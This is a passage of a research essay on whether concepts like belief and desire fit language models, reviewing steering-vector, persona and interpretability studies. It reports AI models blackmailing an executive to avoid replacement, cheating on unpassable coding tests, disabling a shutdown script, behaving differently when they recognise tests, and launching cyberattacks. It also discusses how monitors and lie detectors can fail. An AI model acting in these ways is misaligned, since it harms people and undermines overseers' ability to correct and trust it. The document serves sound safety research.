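Another of their experiments also supports the view that the state resembles a belief about where the cheese is, rather than a desire for it. They subtracted the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese, and called the result the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations, the network became much less likely to head for the cheese. A weakened desire could also explain this, but in most mazes the network behaved just as it did when they removed the cheese from the picture. The vector also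 worked in other mazes only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector had no effect, although a stronger desire for cheese should have made the network pursue it more.

A vector for the corner may have been closer to a desire. Adding it drew the network further into the corner, and Mini and colleagues suggest that doing so raised the corner's priority. But subtracting it did nothing, which is hard to explain if the vector simply measured how attractive the corner was.

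### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues applied the same subtraction to character traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate, or make things up. They called the results persona vectors. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the method. A model answers the same questions under two kinds of instruction, one encouraging the trait and the other asking only for helpfulness. Researchers discard unsuitable answers, average the activations for each kind of instruction, and subtract one average from the other, which gives one vector per layer.

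Researchers can suppress a trait by subtracting its persona vector while a model runs. They can also limit how much further training strengthens the trait by adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards, which is known as preventative steering. If the training examples contain sycophantic answers, training will adjust the weights until the model produces such answers. When the added vector already makes the model sycophantic, training changes the weights less, so once the vector is removed, the model should be less sycophantic than if it had been trained without it.

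Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this on three open models. Training on examples of a trait, without steering, raised the models' scores for it from between 4% and 34% to between 89% and 100%. Preventative steering kept their answers coherent but only partly held the trait back. It also changed something that nobody had aimed at, which was how often the models carried out harmful requests. These are the results for the hallucination vector:

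| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, no steering | With the strongest steering | Hallucination score with the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering with the hallucination vector changed how models responded to harmful requests far more than it changed how much they hallucinated. One reason may be that training on the hallucination examples had made the models more compliant. After training on sycophancy examples instead, only 8% of harmful requests succeeded on Llama. Steering may therefore have mostly prevented damage from the training data. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, some of them bad. On the largest model, unsafe behaviour didn't change on one test, but compliance rose from 42% to 59% on another. Each figure comes from a single run, so the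 small differences may be noise. General knowledge scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores and the steered trait would have missed the change in refusals.

Subtracting the vector from the original models while they ran brought both traits below 6%. But when Tang and colleagues did this to Llama with the hallucination vector, its coherence score fell to 40%.

Some traits are much easier to steer than others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53 traits in two open models and concludes that steering mainly brings out behaviour that departs from what developers trained, such as rudeness and exaggeration. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes a similar pattern. Steering vectors raised hallucination scores by over 60 points more than written instructions did, but were 40 to 60 points worse than instructions at making a model play a doctor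 or Marie Curie.

Removing a bad trait from a model doesn't give it the good trait people wanted instead. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model challenge users who deserved it. Steering away from sycophancy raised the rate of deserved challenges only from 16% to 20%. Steering with a vector made from examples of constructive disagreement raised it to 39%, but also raised the rate of undeserved challenges from 1% to 5%.

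### Emotion concepts in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, made vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 very short stories on each of 100 topics, about a character who felt the emotion. It was not allowed to use the emotion word or a close synonym. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They then removed from the vectors the main directions in which activations varied during emotionally neutral conversations, since those might be unrelated to emotion. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* also keeps emotion words out of its input texts.

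In their first steering experiment, the researchers measured the model's preferences by having it choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

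They then used a well-known test in which the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of the model because the final one recognised the test too readily. They set the steering strength to 5% of the activations' usual size.

| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
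|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

The same two vectors also changed how often the model cheated on seven coding tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered equally strongly towards it. It could cheat under this steering without sounding desperate in what it wrote, so someone reading its reasoning would have missed the cause.

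As a side effect, steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. When a user claimed to paint events before they happened, the model normally expressed polite doubt. With "loving" added, it praised the user's gift, and with "calm" subtracted, it told the user in capital letters to see a psychiatrist at once. A lower rate of blackmail also doesn't always mean better behaviour. A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot of anger reduced it because the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten to reveal.

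### From effect to content

Adding a vector can make a model more sycophantic even if the vector doesn't stand for sycophancy. In the emotion experiments, adding the "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting "calm" increased blackmail nearly as much as adding "desperate" did. These results aren't a good reason to conclude that "calm" stands for flattery or for refraining from blackmail.

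Chalmers gives the example of a sycophancy unit that Anthropic found with a sparse autoencoder. The unit may mark a trait of the system rather than a concept it has. He recommends the neutral word "feature", which covers traits and concepts as well as propositions and attitudes.

One way to tell whether a state is a concept or a disposition is to look at what activates it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that the sycophancy features also activate on text in which people flatter one another, which suggests something broader than the assistant's own habit. But a model predicting a flatterer's next words has to produce flattery, so the features could still be a disposition to produce it. A better test would use text that is about flattery without being flattering, such as a dictionary entry or an angry letter about a colleague who flatters the boss.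 A concept of flattery should be active on such text, but a disposition to flatter should not.

The emotion vectors do well on tests of this kind. They respond to situations that suggest an emotion without naming it, and to any character's emotions, including the user's. When the researchers changed a painkiller dose from safe to dangerous and left the rest of the sentence the same, the activations changed. Together with the steering results, this is good evidence that the "desperate" vector represents desperation and that the model uses it to choose what to do, but not that the model *is* desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues make no claim about feelings, and they found that the vectors track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, with no sign of a lasting mood.

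Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, raise a more general problem. Let J stand for the way small changes in activations affect the output. If the later layers ignore some direction v₀, then Jv₀ = 0 and

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Infinitely many vectors therefore have the same effect as v. In tests on two models and five traits, adding a random perpendicular component to the steering vector changed the results very little. Venkatesh and Kurapath also used a second method, which took the direction in which the activations varied most as the steering vector. For positive and negative sentiment in Llama, the two methods gave vectors about 123 degrees apart, but the results were similar.

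This is a good reason not to call any one vector *the* direction for honesty or politeness, but it weakens claims about content less than it seems to. On any theory that requires a system to use its representations, a direction that later layers ignore can't represent anything, so the equivalent vectors may differ only in parts that represent nothing. The pair 123 degrees apart is more puzzling, although two vectors would also give similar results if both barely steered the model.

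Steering best supports a claim about what a representation means when the claim predicts a specific, unobvious effect. For example, when an edit changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a model's plan for a rhyme, the model produced "house", a word that a general disturbance would be unlikely to produce.

### Why a rewarded system need not want reward

None of these methods changes the weights except preventative steering, which uses a vector to control how training changes them. Ordinary training has no such vector, so a trainer has to predict which aims the examples and rewards will produce. The obvious guess is that a system trained with a reward will want the reward.

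A simple rule for training with reward shows why this doesn't follow. After the system takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, the training program changes the weights by

η × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the system gave to the action, and ∇ marks the change in weights that would raise this probability fastest. The small number η sets the size of the step. R only multiplies this change, strengthening whatever led to the action. The system doesn't have to receive R, represent it or prefer it to anything.

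Langosco and colleagues trained the maze network with a more elaborate version of this rule. The network's only input was a picture of the maze. When it reached the cheese, the program recorded a reward of 10 and ended the game. Because the cheese was always near the corner, going to the corner and going to the cheese both led to reward. The network therefore acquired some tendency to do each, but neither tendency is a desire for reward.

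A system could still learn to pursue reward as a goal. A language model's training data includes a great deal about how developers train language models, and the model might learn to aim at whatever scores its answers. Researchers have to check case by case whether this has happened, because the training method doesn't determine it.

### Four accounts of how learning forms aims

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder argued in 2004 that to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward. More exactly, a person wants P if their brain uses its representation of P to help produce the signal that drives reward learning. Acting to get P and enjoying it are normal effects of the desire, not part of it. On this theory, people want the things that set off the signal, such as food or company, not the signal itself.

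Schroeder's theory has odd results for AI. In the maze, the game's program detected the cheese and issued the reward without using the network's representation of cheese. Read strictly, the theory implies that the network wanted nothing and that its trips to the corner were habits. Most chatbots' weights are fixed during use, so they wouldn't want anything either. A trainer who accepts the theory should look at what triggers the learning signal and try to make that signal depend on the system's own recognition of the outcome people care about.

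AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory in 2022, at first as an account of human values. They hold that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, in the circumstances where they ran. A toddler who grabs a cup and tastes juice becomes more likely to grab when juice is in sight, and later learns to plan a trip to the fridge. The learner develops a collection of "shards", each of which influences decisions when particular circumstances activate it. Turner and Pope advise worrying less about writing a perfect reward and more about which computations lead to the rewarded action. Their view also supports varying the circumstances, so that a good shard doesn't depend on the details of one setting.

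Predictive processing starts from the idea that a brain constantly predicts what it will sense and corrects its predictions when they fail. Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, adds that a creature can also reduce the error by acting. Someone who reaches for a cup predicts the sensations of reaching, and their muscles make the prediction true. The quantity that the creature reduces is called free energy:

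F = D(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) − log p(o)

The first term measures how far the creature's beliefs q about the state of the world s are from the best conclusion it could draw from its observations o, so it falls when the beliefs improve. The second term is large when the creature didn't expect its observations, and it falls when the creature acts to bring about what it expects. On this account, a desire is a prediction that the creature makes true instead of revising.

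Jan Kulveit and two colleagues applied this to language models in 2023. They argued that the models fit the theory fairly well but lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. They expected developers to tighten this loop, and warned that models might then reduce their prediction errors by changing the world. The practical advice is to shape what a model predicts about itself and to watch how its outputs become later inputs. Today's agents get immediate feedback on their actions, so the loop is now much tighter.

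According to the persona selection model, described by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, a language model's initial training on text teaches it to simulate many kinds of people and fictional beings, and further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the idea is original, and it is close to the role-play view that Murray Shanahan and others had proposed. They recommend that trainers consider what sort of character would give an answer, as well as whether the answer is good. For example, if a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions secret, rewarding it for denying that it knows them would teach the model that the Assistant is a liar. The developer could avoid this by rewarding it for saying that it can't share them. They also recommend training models on fiction that includes better AI role models than HAL 9000.

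Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. The possibilities range from a network that is a neutral machine for running characters to one that has aims of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. The paper describes an experiment in which a user says that a coin toss will decide whether Claude gets a task it likes or one it dislikes, which is to plan the poisoning of a city's water. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the *user's* sentence with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Before its training as an assistant, the model usually gave the two results about the same probability. The Assistant's preferences apparently affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing, which conflicts with a strict version of the neutral-machine view. But the model might just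 have been avoiding text about poison.

### Training with reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop Claude from blackmailing people in tests like the one with the email assistant. The researchers averaged results over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They started with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22% of the time, and trained copies of it on different sets of examples.

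| Examples added | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with replies that discuss ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with such replies | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises *users* who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

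Every example in the second row showed an AI behaving well in a situation very like the tests, but training on them made little difference. For the third row, the researchers gave the model instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules, then deleted the instructions before training on its replies. Results were similar when each set had exactly 8,000 examples, so the improvement wasn't due to the number of examples.

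The most surprising result came from the advice set, which consists of ordinary conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text resembling the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. A model trained on text resembling the tests can do well on them and still behave badly elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never committed blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

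The title suggests that reasons made the difference, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate reasons from other improvements. In the last step of preparing the advice set, Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%. The rewriting could have improved the judgement, tone and detail of the replies as well as their reasoning. Reasons could also help simply because a model that has learned to write out ethical considerations before acting has those words in its context when it acts, and they make a decent action more likely. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers could train on the same replies with the reasons shuffled between cases.

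Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents that discuss the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs who behave well. This mix reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a model that had started without the usual safety training, even though most of the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. The improvement lasted through later training with rewards. Models learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from chats containing the same information. But they didn't fully identify with what they had read, since they gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think".

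Kutasov and colleagues also added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools to chat exercises in which the tools were useless. Misbehaviour in the tests then fell a little faster. They don't claim that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

### Which accounts predicted the results

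Shard theory has the best claim to have predicted the maze results. It was already public when Mini and colleagues did their study, which Turner supervised. Using three distances, they could predict whether the network would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, although only steps should matter to an efficient maze-solver. This fits shard theory, which describes just this kind of attraction, activated by seeing cheese nearby. But the prediction was loose, and part of it was unlikely to fail because the researchers chose this network knowing that it sometimes ignored the cheese.

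Shard theory explains the results of *Teaching Claude Why* less well. It fits the findings that chat-only training didn't carry over to work with tools and that adding tools to the exercises helped. But a simple version of the theory would predict that practice at resisting temptation helps most in similar temptations, and training on giving advice to users helped at least as much with far less text. Turner and Pope could reply that the training strengthened the reasoning behind the advice, which both settings share, but they would be fitting the explanation to the result after the fact.

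The persona selection model came closest to predicting the effect of the stories. If a model learns how AIs behave from its training text, better stories should improve its behaviour, even if they never mention blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues found a further sign of this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if it were drawing on other fictional AIs. But the evidence isn't independent, because the two papers share authors and Anthropic was already using these training methods when it published the persona selection model in February 2026.

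The persona account also fits some results that it did not clearly predict. In 2025, researchers trained models to write insecure code and were surprised that the models also began to express a wish to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that code with hidden flaws suggests a malicious author, while insecure code written on request suggests an obedient one. Preventative steering may work in a similar way, since both methods give the bad behaviour during training a cause other than a change in the Assistant's character.

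Active inference also implies that changing a model's predictions about itself will change what it does, so the stories support active inference about as well as they support the persona account. A test to separate the two accounts would have to vary whether the model takes a story to be about itself. If stories about AIs quite unlike Claude helped just as much, that would favour the persona account, in which the model draws on a general stock of characters, over active inference, in which it acts on predictions about itself.

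Schroeder's theory predicted none of these results. The documents and the advice set changed behaviour without any reward, so on his account they can't have worked by making anything count as a reward. He could say that the models acquired new beliefs or habits rather than new desires. But that would do little to help a trainer predict what a model will do next, because the changed behaviour appeared in situations the training never covered.

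## Whether ideas about minds fit AI and help its study

Schroeder's theory of desire was little help in predicting how new documents would change Claude's behaviour. The theory may be wrong about desire, or "desire" may not describe anything inside a language model. If it doesn't, a better theory of desire won't help. Even if it does, philosophers' theories may be no use to the people who study these systems. These doubts need separate answers, because a concept can fit a system even if no theory of the concept has any practical value.

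### Folk psychology as a failed theory

In 1981 the philosopher Paul Churchland argued that folk psychology is a theory of what causes human behaviour, and a bad one. He said it doesn't explain sleep, mental illness or most of learning, has barely changed since ancient Greece, and doesn't connect with what neuroscientists know about the brain. He expected scientists to drop the concepts of belief and desire, just as chemists dropped phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, once they understood the role of oxygen. He and Patricia Churchland also objected, as Chalmers puts it, that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms with much of the vagueness of ordinary language.

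The argument for abandoning folk psychology looks stronger for AI than for people. Humans developed folk psychology to deal with other humans, so there is little reason to expect it to fit a network trained on text. But Smolin and Wilder could predict the best models' answers to many questions about a case from one number that behaved like a credence, and a worthless theory shouldn't predict so well. Credence refines the everyday idea of belief, so their result suggests that researchers can improve everyday concepts of mind instead of abandoning them.

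Chalmers expects improvements of this kind, and expects something close to goals and models of the world to survive them. An eliminativist could accept much of this. Paul Churchland, an eliminativist, thought brains represent things, and he described their states as points in a high-dimensional space, much as interpretability researchers now describe activations. But he denied that these states are anything like sentences that a person believes or desires.

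The division between belief and desire may not fit language models well. When Claude's activations represented "rabbit" as the end of the next line of a poem, that state was both a prediction about the text and a plan for writing it. If many of a model's states are like this, researchers can't sort them neatly into beliefs and goals. The division is clearer for facts that don't depend on what the model writes, such as where a city is.

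### Beliefs with no place of their own

Around 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon used neural networks to argue that there might be no beliefs. Folk psychology treats beliefs as separate states. If a woman believes that her phone is in the kitchen and also that there is coffee there, and she goes to the kitchen, we assume it makes sense to ask which belief made her go.

Ramsey and his colleagues trained a very small network to judge whether 16 statements, such as "dogs have fur", were true. The same few units and weights produced all the answers, so no part of the network stored only one answer. They then trained another network on the same statements plus one more. Its weights were quite different, and the researchers found nothing in the two networks that corresponded to a shared belief. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs as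 folk psychology understands them.

Experiments on larger networks have weakened this argument as it applies to states that are active at a given moment. Researchers can identify a network's representation of which person a text places in which country, and they can change a rhyme it has planned without spoiling the rest of the poem. The argument is stronger when applied to what a model stores in its weights. For example, the edit that made GPT-J place the Eiffel Tower in Rome seems to have changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower is.

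Chalmers replies more generally that a system can have attitudes even if belief and desire aren't basic parts of its design. Humans may be systems of this kind, and we still explain one another's actions by what we believe and want. This reply works if beliefs are dispositions, or if having a belief just means being best interpreted as having it. It doesn't satisfy someone who thinks each belief must be a separate stored state.

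The reply also leaves out how a network reaches its answers, which researchers need to know, along with what it believes, to predict the effect of an edit. Suppose two networks both answer yes when asked whether the capital of France is either Paris or Lyon. One has stored exactly that claim, while the other has stored only that the capital is Paris and infers the rest. Based on their dispositions, researchers would attribute the same belief to both. But if someone edits the stored fact about Paris to name Marseille, the second network's answer should change, while the first has no such fact to edit.

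Chalmers accepts that explanations in terms of procedures often predict better, but he defends explanations in terms of attitudes because people can understand them, they give a system's reasons for acting, and they capture patterns that a list of computations would miss. For example, two coding agents with quite different internals might both delete a failing test because they want a passing result, and a developer who knew this could take the same precaution against both.

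### Human words for unfamiliar systems

In 2022 Murray Shanahan gave a milder warning about words such as "knows" and "believes". Nobody is confused when someone says that a phone thinks it is in another time zone, but a chatbot answers so fluently that people may take such a remark literally and expect it to have the other traits of a human mind. Shanahan recommended remembering that a bare language model only predicts words, but he allowed that words like "knows" would better fit a system that could check its claims against the world. Coding agents now do this whenever they run a program and revise it, so the warning applies less to them.

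Even if AI systems have beliefs and desires, their psychology could be very different from ours. For example, models that have learned that A is B sometimes miss that B is A, whereas a person who learns that one woman is another's mother can usually say who the daughter is. Chalmers replies that at least the familiar link between belief, desire and action must hold, because it is part of what believing and wanting are.

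That seems right, but it guarantees very little. We judge other people by many other principles too. For example, we expect someone who apologises to be less likely to repeat the offence, and living things to resist being killed. Neither expectation follows from that link, so researchers need separate evidence before applying either to an AI.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a case where the obvious human explanation for a model's behaviour, a wish to survive, was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that would shut it down if it requested the next problem before finishing them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions and sometimes put the maths first. When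 the researchers made clear that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

The explanation that passed this test still refers to what the model was trying to do and how it understood its instructions. This supports Chalmers's view that belief-like and goal-like states can help explain AI, even when the human motives that first come to mind do not.

Chalmers argues that belief doesn't depend on undiscovered details of the human brain. If it did, Martians without those details couldn't have beliefs even if they seemed to, and he thinks the ordinary word "belief" isn't that narrow. If he is wrong about the word, researchers can use generalized attitudes, which don't depend on such details.

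### The case that interpretability needs philosophy

Williams and colleagues argue that philosophers can help interpretability researchers define what they are looking for, distinguish things that share a name, and design experiments to tell them apart. Their main example is research on introspection, where a philosopher's distinction between self-knowledge and an outsider's inference led to Binder and colleagues' experiment.

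Williams and colleagues give an invented example about deception. Suppose researchers find three circuits in a model, each of which hides information. The first conceals dangerous abilities from regulators, the second withholds public figures' home addresses, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with sharp chest pain and tells them to get emergency help. A search for concealment could flag all three. Developers should probably remove only the first, but they need reasons to treat it differently, such as whether the person denied the information has a right to it. Williams and colleagues think ethics gives developers terms for stating their reasons so that others can challenge them, though they don't claim that ethicists judge such cases better than other people.

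They also answer six objections, the most serious of which is a demand for proof that philosophy has led to progress. They reply that influential work on how parts of a network cause its outputs cites philosophers on causation and explanation, and they point again to introspection. Citing philosophers doesn't show that the research would have been worse without them. The work on causes also draws on philosophy of science, so it is weak evidence that theories of belief or desire are useful for studying AI.

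Another objection is that AI researchers can do the philosophy themselves. Williams and colleagues agree that they sometimes can, but say that doing it well takes training and knowledge of the literature, and that philosophers can help them avoid reinventing old ideas. The record is mixed. It took a philosopher, Harding, to turn theories of representation into a set of experimental conditions. But Nanda and colleagues, who are AI researchers, worked out for themselves that the Othello network represents discs as "mine" and "yours", and explained clearly why it matters which content researchers attribute to a representation.

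Williams and colleagues concede that many philosophers don't know enough about AI to be useful. They recommend joint supervision of students, visits to laboratories by philosophers, and papers that apply philosophical ideas for readers who don't have time to read the original literature.

### How much the fields cite each other

A study by Michael Prinzing, which Williams and colleagues cite, offers limited evidence on this dispute because it measures how often philosophers use science, not how often AI researchers use philosophy. Prinzing used a GPT model to examine citations in 38,442 articles from 21 philosophy journals. According to the summary in Daily Nous' *Philosophy*, fewer than 10% of the articles cited any empirical work in the early 1970s, compared with over 50% by the 2020s. The increase is a fair answer to the complaint that philosophers ignore empirical research, although one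 reader of the summary suggested that some of it may come from articles citing more work of every kind.

A 2019 study by Frank and colleagues, whose abstract appears in New Savanna's *After 1990 AI stopped citing work in psychology [empirical evidence]* (2024), traced citations in AI research back to 1950. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Citations of psychology peaked in the 1960s and had fallen a long way by 1990. The study came out before most research on language models and covers all of AI, so it can't show how much interpretability researchers use philosophy today. Williams and colleagues say that those who do are still a minority, but they don't give a figure.

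A commenter on the blog suggested that the decline may be harmless, because people who build aeroplanes don't need to cite work on birds. This is a good point about building AI, but it is weaker for research that describes the finished system as believing, planning or deceiving, since these terms come from the study of minds.

### A sceptic who builds AI

Cappelen and Dever encountered the practical doubt when they approached people who build AI systems. The builders were friendly, but none of them seemed to take the philosophical questions seriously. Cappelen and Dever invented an engineer called Alfred to speak for them. Alfred would welcome mathematics that lowered his error rates, but he doubts that philosophers have anything like that to offer.

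In the dialogue, a philosopher asks Alfred about a program that examines a photograph of a mole and prints the chance that it is malignant. Alfred says the program doesn't really tell the doctor anything, and that it is a reliable tool whose programmer chose labels doctors would find convenient. The philosopher asks what would happen if a mischievous programmer made it print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder" instead. Alfred agrees that it would still be a mole detector, because of how it was trained. So the output can't get its meaning from the programmer's wishes.

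Alfred then tries to do without meaning. He doesn't care whether a detector's beep means anything, as long as it beeps when a pedestrian is in the road and the driver swerves, just as he wouldn't ask what a hammer means. The philosopher replies that we use hammers to do things but detectors to learn things, and that a passenger has to tell a self-driving car where to go. Alfred imagines a car that gets the destination from the passenger's calendar. By the end, the philosopher claims only that talk of content is no more dispensable for AI than for people, whom we could also treat as obstacles to steer around, and Alfred agrees to hear more.

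Cappelen and Dever admit that they haven't refuted Alfred. They also warn that philosophers will offer engineers conflicting theories with no clear way to choose between them. Alfred's view also has some historical support. When Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher, compared machine learning to alchemy in 2017, Yann LeCun of Facebook replied that inventions usually come before the theories that explain them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics.

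Alfred's position is reasonable as long as he can measure the errors he cares about. Anthropic's researchers could not do this in 2025. In their existing tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When they subtracted a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts, one about being tested and one about real use, the rate rose to about 8%. Alfred's error rate would have misled him unless he knew whether the model took itself to be in a test. But the researchers did not need a theory of belief to correct the problem by subtracting a vector.

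### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind uses this case to explain why its interpretability team changed direction. The team had been trying to work out nearly everything a network does. It now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress with "proxy tasks", tests on current models that stand in for an aim involving future models. One task is to find a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

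*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives two main reasons for the team's pivot. Newer models show behaviour worth studying, including signs of scheming and of awareness of tests, and the more ambitious research had produced disappointing results. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly improving how accurately they reconstructed activations, without learning whether this made them useful. Results on practical tasks were mixed. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but did worse than simple probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

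This change makes some questions about minds more important. Google DeepMind recommends studying whether models have goals, beliefs and intent, because knowing what a goal is in a model would help researchers check whether it had acquired one. The team also wants evidence that doesn't rely on its own theoretical terms. It would count a rise in blackmail after steering as better evidence than a claim that some component "represents" awareness of tests. By that standard, an account of belief is worth having only if it leads to predictions that researchers wouldn't otherwise have made. One such prediction might be that a belief about being tested should affect many kinds of task, while an association with test-like wording should not.

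Philosophers may find the Google DeepMind team's timetable harder to meet. The team tries to get a good indication within two weeks of whether a new direction is working, while the main theories of content took decades to develop. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that demanding a route to impact steers people away from deep discoveries. Another replied that most progress by far comes in small steps. The team doesn't want ambitious research to stop, but would judge it by its practical results too.

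### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. For years it had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what he calls model cognition at different levels of abstraction.

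AI systems, including Claude, have done real harm or tried to hide what they did. Some launched cyberattacks on real people and systems. Lindsey says that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. If an agent attacked a real company, an investigator will want to know whether it thought the company was part of an exercise. The answer affects what developers should fix, since the agent might need a better way to recognise real targets or a stronger aversion to attacking anyone.

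The other main reason is that models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only their outputs may miss more. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that read activations.

Both laboratories have given up complete explanation as their main aim, and they now ask more often what a model believes and intends. This makes a philosopher more useful to them if he or she can say how to tell whether a particular incident came from a mistaken belief or a bad goal. They have less use for a theory that nobody could apply until researchers had explained the whole network.

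### Obstacles in practice

The most basic obstacle is that nobody can check a monitor's results against a known record of the model's attitudes, so it is hard to know how well the monitor works. Suppose a lie detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest replies, and one reply in 1,000 is a lie. Out of 100,000 replies, it would flag 90 of the 100 lies and 1,998 of the 99,900 honest replies, so only about 4% of its warnings would be correct. An auditor needs the 90% and 2% rates to calculate this, but researchers can measure them only on replies they already know to be honest or dishonest.

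Researchers can plant a goal or a false belief in a model so that they know the correct answer when they test a method for detecting it. Google DeepMind uses such models but holds projects based on them to a higher standard, because a model altered this way may have quirks that ordinary ones lack. It also warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on a test by catching only open statements such as "I should lie now" and still miss more careful lying.

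Theories of mind can't supply the missing answers as long as they disagree. Read strictly, Schroeder's theory implies that a chatbot whose weights no longer change wants nothing, so searching it for dangerous desires would be pointless. But by Stalnaker's definition, a coding agent that keeps trying different ways to pass its tests wants to pass them. This definition is more useful to a developer trying to predict what the agent will do next. Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief and that disputes over which is the real one are at least partly verbal. Researchers can act on this by saying exactly which disposition or internal state they are measuring.

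Probes work well when the target is known, as Nanda found, but each one detects only what someone trained it to find. An auditor also needs to find goals that nobody suspected. Natural language autoencoders can suggest some of these, but researchers have to check each suggestion with another method.

Reading a model's written reasoning used to be the easiest way to check why it acted as it did, and was enough to suggest why Gemini disabled its shutdown script. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

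A model's silence about being tested can mislead researchers even when they can edit its activations. Several of the steering vectors they tried on Sonnet 4.5 completely stopped it from mentioning that it was in a test, but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone. The model may still have recognised the test without saying so, or it may have had no inclination to blackmail under those edits. If models seldom mention that they suspect a test, researchers can't tell which edits suppress those mentions.
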